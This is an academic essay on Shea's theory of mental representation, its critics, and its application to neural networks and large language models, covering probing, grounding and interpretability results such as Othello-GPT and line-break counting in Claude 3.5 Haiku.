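Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, questions the theory's starting point, that representations explain success and failure. He thinks that cognitive science instead explains departures from the null hypothesis, meaning what we would expect if the things measured were unrelated. For example, what students write in an exam after reading a page is correlated with the page's content, and psychologists try to model the processes responsible. A parent may call the exam result a success or a failure, but that judgement plays no part in the model, just as meteorologists do not explain hurricanes as failures even though hurricanes are bad.

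Rupert also lists behaviour to which success and failure hardly seem to apply. The examples include people with delusions who believe that they are dead, people who throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, and people who refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces. In another example, a person who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Shea cannot define success in these cases by the person's goals, because goals already have content. Biological needs do not help much either, since the need for food has no obvious connection to a doodle on a notebook.

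Rupert's alternative treats the history of an internal state as one variable among many in a statistical model. For example, suppose one of a person's internal states has tended to be active when Pat was in the room. We can ask how much the strength of that past association accounts for variation in whether the person greets Pat now. Learning, evolution and past causal contact could each account for part of the behaviour, and none of them would have to determine what counts as success. Rupert would also drop the distinction between personal and subpersonal states, since both kinds can enter the same model.

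Shea agrees that much of cognitive science does not set out to explain success. He distinguishes what cognitive scientists study from which behaviours count as successes that correct representation could explain. Delusions fit his account because misrepresenting the world explains part of what goes wrong in patients' lives. In priming, as with "stamp" and "lamp", properties of the vehicles explain the result, rather than their contents. He adds that calling a behaviour successful does not mean praising it, since a person who stabs someone in the heart may have represented everything correctly.

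Shea also defends his choice of task functions by arguing again that stabilization, robustness and exploitable relations form a natural cluster, which tend to occur together because of how selection and learning work. He thinks covariation in a large set of data cannot show what is special about representation, because it is common to every science.

This last point is a difficulty for Rupert. If the state becomes active when Pat's twin walks in, the statistical model can record a weaker association, but nothing in it makes the activation a mistake. Shea replies less fully to the objection about the range of cases. He needs content determined in successful behaviour to carry over to delusions and doodles. Rupert points out that Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and processing in a delusion may be different. The natural cluster explains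 why many organisms have representations of Shea's kind, but not why every state that psychologists call a representation should be of that kind.

### Are simple representations really representations?

The neuroscientist John Krakauer, another contributor to the 2021 forum, objected that Shea's theory covers systems too simple to have representations. As Shea describes the objection, Krakauer thinks that to have representations, a system must at least have a model it can use when it is not responding directly to what the model is about. Philosophers call this *decoupling*. A person planning a route at home uses a decoupled representation of the streets, whereas the frog's cell just passes a signal to the tongue.

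Shea thinks this confuses how we find out that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures it describes are present on earth too. Similarly, what makes content explanatory in planning also exists in simpler systems, even though we may be able to explain their behaviour without mentioning content. Shea also denies that his theory counts every system as representational. A frog with a destroyed brain can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body, using different limbs. This looks like a robust outcome, but if separate direct mechanisms produce it, the frog is not using representations.

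The reply is consistent, but it weakens the link between content and explanation. Shea set out to show why content gives us better explanations, but he now accepts that some representations have "little or no explanatory value". The analogy with relativity also assumes that simple and complex systems share the same underlying property, which Krakauer doubts.

### Is structural representation a distinct kind?

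The psychologist Randy Gallistel agrees with Shea that processing matters to content. In *Where meanings arise and how* (2020), he holds that the meanings of the brain's messages arise from the inferences that its processing allows. He describes this using a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. In his view, the results of a computation on symbols must match the properties of the things the symbols refer to.

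Shea distinguishes computations whose steps match relations in the world from structural representation, in which a relation between vehicles itself represents something and affects later processing. For example, the link between two place cells can represent that two places are close. Gallistel uses the term "functioning isomorphism" for both cases. He and Shea agree that the brain uses relations between representations of places in this way, but not relations between representations of colours.

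The distinction between correlation and structural correspondence can be hard to apply. In Shea's toy machine, the difference between the levels of *t* and *r* matches the distance to the power source, and the next component responds to that difference. This seems to meet the definition of an exploitable structural correspondence, although Shea presents the machine as a case of correlation. He could reply that δ represents the distance, so the relation between *t* and *r* does not have to, but the definition does not obviously rule out both representing it.

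Elisabeth Camp, the third contributor to the 2021 forum, showed that the case of the rat's hippocampus is also less clear than it appeared. As Shea reports, she described three ways in which a brain could use place cells:

- The first system keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved. Links between cells may have helped to create the list, but each entry works like a short sentence.
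- The second runs through chains of cells and uses the time each step takes to estimate how far apart the places are.
- The third lets activity spread through one large network that represents the layout of the whole area at once.

Shea accepts that only the second and third systems use structural representation, and that only the third deserves the name "cognitive map". He also concedes that much of the evidence he cited from sequences of place-cell firing fits the first system. This is a substantial concession about his main example, though neuroscientists have not settled how route choice works. The concession does not affect his definition, which clearly classifies each system.

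Other philosophers draw the boundary more strictly. William Ramsey argued that an internal state should count as a representation only if it plays a role like that of a familiar representation, such as a map or model. Several later writers have built on this idea, requiring that a structural representation correspond to its target and guide action, and that the system be able to use it offline and detect errors in it. Shea requires neither offline use nor error detection. The stricter account treats structural representations as a distinctive class because they work like models. Shea distinguishes them from correlational representations by whether later processing uses a relation between vehicles, so a small change in wiring could turn one kind into the other.

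### How much correlation does the theory need?

Gallistel also objected to Shea's weak notion of correlational information, which requires only that one state changes the probability of another. According to Shea, Gallistel thought the theory needed a stronger notion and would then run into a problem familiar from research on animal learning. Measuring how strongly a tone predicts food requires knowing how often food comes without the tone, but there is no obvious way to count the occasions on which the tone did not sound.

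Shea answers that he needs no measure of strength. He needs only the probability of a condition C and its probability given the internal state R, and he says that his definition does not depend on what happens when R is absent. This is not quite right, as the rules of probability show:

P(C | R) − P(C) = (1 − P(R)) × (P(C | R) − P(C | not R))

Unless R is always present, the left side is zero exactly when C is equally likely with and without R. So cases without R do affect whether R carries information. Shea's main point still holds, because he needs the probabilities only to differ, by any amount, and task functions and processing then narrow down the content. But he still has to say which occasions count, and his definition of regions only partly specifies them.

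Gallistel suggested using *mutual information* instead, a measure of how much information a whole set of signals carries about a set of conditions. Shea replies that this measure does not specify what any one signal represents. It may help explain why the brain uses the signals it does, but what a brain represents depends on the code it actually uses, which need not be the most efficient one.

### Can perception represent probabilities?

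In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, Gross applies the theory to a dispute about vision. Drivers tend to speed up in fog because low contrast makes motion look slower. One explanation is that the visual system combines unclear evidence with an expectation that things move slowly, much as a statistician would. But a system could behave this way without representing probabilities.

Gross therefore turns to experiments that measured brain activity. In one, people judged the orientation of striped patches while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. From this activity, the researchers estimated how precisely the brain had encoded the orientation on each trial. When the estimated precision was higher, people's answers varied less, even for the same patch. A later experiment found similar results in macaques. The philosopher Ned Block objects that a system can be sensitive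 to something without representing it. Pea plant roots, for example, respond to how much the nutrient supply varies, but few people would say that the plants represent this variability.

On Shea's theory, Gross can say that the brain's states represent probabilities if they carry information about them and this helps to explain how perception performs its task functions. However, a person can either believe that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain or simply be 70 per cent confident that it will rain. The probability is part of what the person believes in the first case, and is how strongly they believe it in the second. Gross argues that perception could work in the second way, and finds no decisive reason to choose between the two.

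Shea proposes a test for whether probability is part of a signal's content or part of how an animal represents a speed. Suppose an animal learned to act on a signal when objects moved at an average of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average later changes to 95 and the standard deviation to 15. If the gap between the two distributions explains how often the animal now goes wrong, the probability is part of the content. Otherwise, it is part of how the animal represents the speed. The test may not separate the two cases, because an animal that was too confident about the speed would also go wrong more often. Shea allows that there may be no fact of the matter for states this simple.

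A related problem arises if perception represents things that do not exist outside the mind. Dupre notes that some philosophers think the mind constructs colour, and that their views pose problems for Shea. On Shea's account of correlation, the brain's states must correlate with a condition in the world. In his example of colour and motion, that condition would be the way surfaces reflect light, for which he uses "colour" as shorthand. But if states of colour vision do not track any such property, they get no colour content from correlation, and Shea would have to find it in another exploitable relation.

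## What does the theory say about representations inside neural networks?

In the book, Shea applies the theory to ALCOVE, a small neural network that John Kruschke published in 1992 as a model of how people learn categories. Its input units respond to features of an object, such as size and brightness. Each hidden unit, between input and output, becomes active when the network is given one particular object, or *exemplar*. The output units sort objects into category A or B, and Shea supposes that the network then puts each object into the box for that category.

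Training gives this network task functions, which are outcomes that it produces robustly and that were stabilized by their past effects. It replaces connection weights that tend to send objects to the wrong box and keeps those that send them to the right one, so the trained network has its present weights partly because they led to correct sorting.

A hidden unit's activity raises the probability that certain input units are active, that the object has a certain look, that it is exemplar 1, and that it belongs in category A. Under Shea's theory, the unit represents the condition whose correlation with its activity most directly explains how the network performs its task (the UE information), which he takes here to be the presence of exemplar 1. The network first identifies the object and then assigns it to a category. If we said that the hidden units represented category A, we would be describing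 the network as working out the category twice, and we would leave out the identification step.

Shea's evidential test, which is to find the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger, does not settle this case. The test works at the output, where a stronger correlation with the category would help most, and at the input, where a stronger correlation with visual features would. But suppose exemplars 1 and 2 both belong in box A. If the unit for exemplar 1 responds to exemplar 2 by mistake, the object still goes into the right box. Strengthening the unit's correlation with exemplar 1 therefore improves sorting exactly as much as strengthening its correlation with category A. Shea has to rely instead on which description better explains how the network works.

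A causal fact supports Shea's choice, though Egan distrusts rankings of explanations like this one. Exemplars 1 and 2 have separate hidden units, each with its own connections to the output. If exemplar 2 were reassigned to box B, the network could learn this by changing the connections of one unit. It could not do so if its hidden units registered only the category. Anyone can check such facts in a network this small by looking at the wiring, but it is much harder to find out which algorithm a large language model runs.

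### What a language model would need

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. In *posttraining*, developers train it further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its responses.

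On Shea's theory, a state inside a language model has content only if training has stabilized some outcome, the model produces that outcome robustly, and the state's relation to some condition helps explain how the model does so. Pretraining clearly stabilizes something, since it keeps weights that predict the text well. Robustness is more controversial, because some critics think language models only reproduce memorized patterns. A giant look-up table could pair each familiar input with a suitable output without representing anything.

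Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against this picture using tests on unfamiliar inputs. In one test, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board's layout. At its best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When they retrained it on records that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games and tested it on the full range, 99.98 per cent were legal. In another test, researchers gave a GPT model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. When the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the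 relations among colours, the model scored 36 per cent.

These results are good evidence of robustness, because a table of memorized answers would not explain them. The score of 34 per cent shows much less robustness than the Othello result does. Neither result shows what any particular internal state represents.

### Does training give a model functions about the world?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it is unclear whether its internal states can represent cities and weather or only patterns in what people write about them. The best-known argument that these states can represent the world is from Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which they later revised. Following Shea and other naturalistic philosophers, they hold that a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying that information.

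The informational link is easier to establish than the history, which is the main subject of dispute. People write about harbours because harbours exist, so text carries information about them. This link is indirect, but so is our link to Aristotle, whom we know only through texts.

Shea's requirement that the explanation be unmediated makes this harder for pretraining than it may look. Suppose a state inside a model is active when the text mentions a coastal city. The state correlates both with the city being on the coast and with writers' tendency to use words such as "harbour" and "ferry" about it. Both correlations help explain how the model predicts text, but the second does so directly, while the first does so only because people usually write about coastal cities that way. Now suppose many writers wrongly think a certain inland city is on the coast. The model will predict their sentences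 better if the state is active for that city too. By the same reasoning used to conclude that the frog's cell represents flies instead of black dots, the state represents how people write.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that pretraining can still be enough in some domains. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers found patterns in its activity that encode whether each square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

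The Othello example is of limited help with cities, because a list of moves determines the board position exactly. The position is therefore as much a fact about the list as about a game, and a model that tracks it is tracking both. What people write about a city can be false, so a model could track the text without tracking the city.

Posttraining offers a better way for a model's states to come to represent the world. If developers reward true answers, a state that is active for the inland city now causes errors that training corrects, so tracking which cities are on the coast becomes more useful than tracking what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model can have such states and still get facts wrong, because what the states represent depends on what training selected them to do. In the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they conclude that a model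 needs neither a body nor any input besides text to have such states.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that people rate the model's answers. Shea's theory allows feedback from people, since it counts a parent's smile. But if the raters share the mistake about the inland city, training will reward the model for repeating it. Training may then directly stabilize answers that raters approve of, and facts about the coast would explain the approval only because raters are usually right. The explanation would again be mediated, this time by the raters' judgments. This problem would not arise where the world itself determines the reward, as when a program runs or crashes. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that it stabilizes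 some internal states because they help to bring about a physical result.

Developers also intend their chatbots to give true answers, and on Shea's definition that intention could give the chatbots a task function. But the content of the chatbots' representations would then depend on what the developers intended, and Coelho Mollo and Millière want content that does not depend on human interpretation.

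Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that posttraining should determine whether a model's states have content, since it is a fairly marginal procedure and models were already impressive before it. Grindrod also imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would still predict new sentences well, so predicting a language does not require any relation to a world.

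The imagined case shows only that pretraining can fail to produce content about the world. The objection about marginal procedures is weak on Shea's theory because, as with the swamp macaque, function depends on what stabilized a behaviour, not on what first made it possible. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that posttraining is increasingly central to what models can do. But if most of a model's internal states formed during pretraining, anyone claiming that one of them represents the world would have to show that later training helped preserve it.

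### Why finding information in a network is not enough

Researchers often look for representations inside a model by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict some property from the model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. If a probe can predict whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences it was not trained on, the model's activity carries information about number.

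This establishes a correlation, but the model may not use it. For example, a layer might have two units, *u* and *v*, that are both 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, but only *u* affects the choice of verb. A probe attached to *v* would identify the subject's number correctly every time, yet changing *v* would never change the verb. On Shea's theory, *v* does not represent number, because the information it carries plays no part in explaining how the model performs the task.

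Probes can also detect the wrong property. Millière and Buckner describe probes that researchers trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. These probes seem to have detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

Researchers test whether a model uses information in its internal activity by changing that activity and checking how the output changes. If erasing only the information about whether a subject is singular or plural makes the model choose the wrong verb forms, the model was relying on that information. By itself, this test can't distinguish between properties that occur together. A state that seemed to register plural subjects might instead register nouns ending in "s", and a researcher would need words such as "children"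 to tell the two apart.

Millière and Buckner also describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads the internal state as plural, and changing the state to singular corrects the verb, the error probably came from a misrepresentation of number, like the toy machine's faulty reading of its position. But the test assumes that the state is supposed to track number. Millière and Buckner think only a theory of content can justify this assumption, usually by appealing to a history of selection.

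Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns these ideas into three requirements for representation. As Yetman reports them, a pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a given task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Like Shea, Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure.

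Yetman keeps more of Shea's account of information than of his account of success. On Yetman's view, an internal state R of a system represents a feature *z* if:

- R carries information about *z*;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*; and
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Yetman measures information by mutual information, which is above zero whenever some state of R changes the probability of some value of *z*. The first condition is therefore about as weak as Shea's notion of correlation. Yetman also takes from Shea the two kinds of relation, correlation and structural correspondence, and the idea that representations give a unified explanation of robust behaviour. But Yetman does not require that a representation could be wrong, and drops Shea's link between representation and success. For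 example, someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city.

The map is a poor test of Shea's theory, because a map's content comes from the people who make and read it. Shea could also say that the traveller's failure comes from how the map is used, since he never claims that misrepresentation explains every failure. Without a history of success, both of Shea's swamp macaques would satisfy Yetman's conditions as soon as they formed, and the conditions would not determine which one was making a mistake. Yetman avoids part of this difficulty by staying neutral on whether language models represent text or the world, but a standard of correctness matters most for that question.

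### Do networks use structure?

Words with similar meanings tend to have similar patterns of activity in a language model, so relations among the patterns often match relations among things. On Shea's theory, such a match represents something only if the model's processing responds to it. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* applies this requirement to the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models.

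A transformer contains *attention heads*, components that compare the activity at one token with the activity at others and combine information according to the result. They make the comparison with the dot product, a number that depends on how two patterns of activity relate, so they can make use of relations between patterns. Mallory contrasts them with the older recurrent network, which compresses all its earlier input into one running state and has no operation for comparing the patterns of separate words. Mallory also thinks that a single model contains several kinds of representation, including some whose relations to one another mean nothing.

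Mallory first required each vehicle to correspond to a different thing, but now accepts the philosopher Corey Maley's criticism of this condition. The change brings Mallory closer to Shea, who allows two vehicles to correspond to the same thing. But attention satisfies only part of Shea's definition. The relation it responds to must also match a relation that matters for the task, and researchers have to show this for each attention head.

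Millière and Buckner think that Othello-GPT meets Shea's conditions for structural correspondence, because the geometry of its activity maps onto the board and altering that activity changes its moves. But when researchers change the pattern for one square and the moves the model treats as legal change accordingly, this shows only that the model uses that pattern's correlation with the square. To show structural representation, they would also have to show that the model responds to a relation between the patterns for two squares, and that this relation matches one on the board. Other research that Millière and Buckner cite suggests that the model relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb.

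*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offers a better candidate. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose lines can hold 60 characters and the current line has 54. A space and a four-letter word will fit, but a space and a nine-letter word will not, so the line should break before the longer word. The model receives tokens of varying length, and its input does not include their character counts.

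Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's activity moves along a curve as the number of characters in the line grows, with nearby numbers at nearby points. Groups of features each respond to part of the range, and the researchers compare them to the place cells in a rat's brain. Attention heads then twist the curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line. The model combines this estimate with the length of the next word to predict whether a line break is due. The researchers confirmed this account by altering the internal activity. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they call visual illusions.

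They wanted to explain a mechanism, not test a theory of content, but Shea's conditions fit the case well. Pretraining stabilized correct line breaks because the training text included fixed-width lines, and the model predicts these breaks for many different sentences. The activity along the curve correlates with the number of characters and, less closely, with the number of tokens. Only characters determine whether a word fits, so the correlation with characters gives the unmediated explanation of correct line breaks. When a visual illusion makes the model misjudge where a line should end, a wrong count explains the error. The dispute about text and world does not arise here, because line length is a property of the text.

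The case for structural representation is also stronger here than in Othello-GPT. The attention heads respond to the relation between the current count and the line width, and this relation corresponds to the space left on the line. But a further state then represents that space, so this example is as hard to classify as δ in Shea's toy machine.

### Rules, words and beliefs

Shea later extended the book's account of algorithms in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, which distinguishes two kinds of computation. A *content-specific* computation depends on what its inputs and outputs are about. Millière and Buckner give the example of a network that has learned to map certain arrangements of pixels to the label "dog". ALCOVE's connections from exemplars to categories seem to be of this kind too. A *non-content-specific* computation applies the same procedure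 to any content, as when someone infers Q from P and "if P then Q", whatever P and Q are. *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) applies the distinction to human thought, where concepts seem to support both kinds.

Networks can learn the more general kind. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that researchers trained to work out the values of variables in short programs, where one variable might take its value from another. It relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but eventually learned a procedure that worked for any variable and any value. The evidence is less clear for language models trained on ordinary text. One study found a general mechanism for judging simple logical arguments, but what the model had learned about the world could override it when a valid argument had a false conclusion.

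None of this determines whether the words a model produces mean anything. Grindrod thinks that question should be answered with theories of linguistic content, not theories of mental content. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker, and a speaker can use them meaningfully by taking part in the existing practice. Grindrod applies two such theories, Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names and Millikan's account of the functions of words, and concludes that the outputs of language models are meaningful. On Evans's account, a model can use a name that people have established, but it cannot help keep that name attached to the person or thing it names.

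Grindrod's conclusion is compatible with Shea's theory. The word "Birmingham" in a chatbot's answer can refer to the city because English speakers use it that way, even if nothing inside the model represents the city. Shea's theory is about the internal states that produce the word, and how English speakers use the word doesn't determine what, if anything, those states represent.

The theory also doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. It covers only subpersonal states, so a model could satisfy all of Shea's conditions without having beliefs. Philosophers who look for beliefs in language models usually require more. Millière and Buckner report one proposal on which a belief-like state must track truth, be consistent with other such states, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model writes. They also note that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question,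 which is evidence against stable beliefs. A chatbot that defends its answer when challenged at least appears to give reasons, which a frog does not, so the features Shea left out may matter more for language models than for the animals he had in mind.
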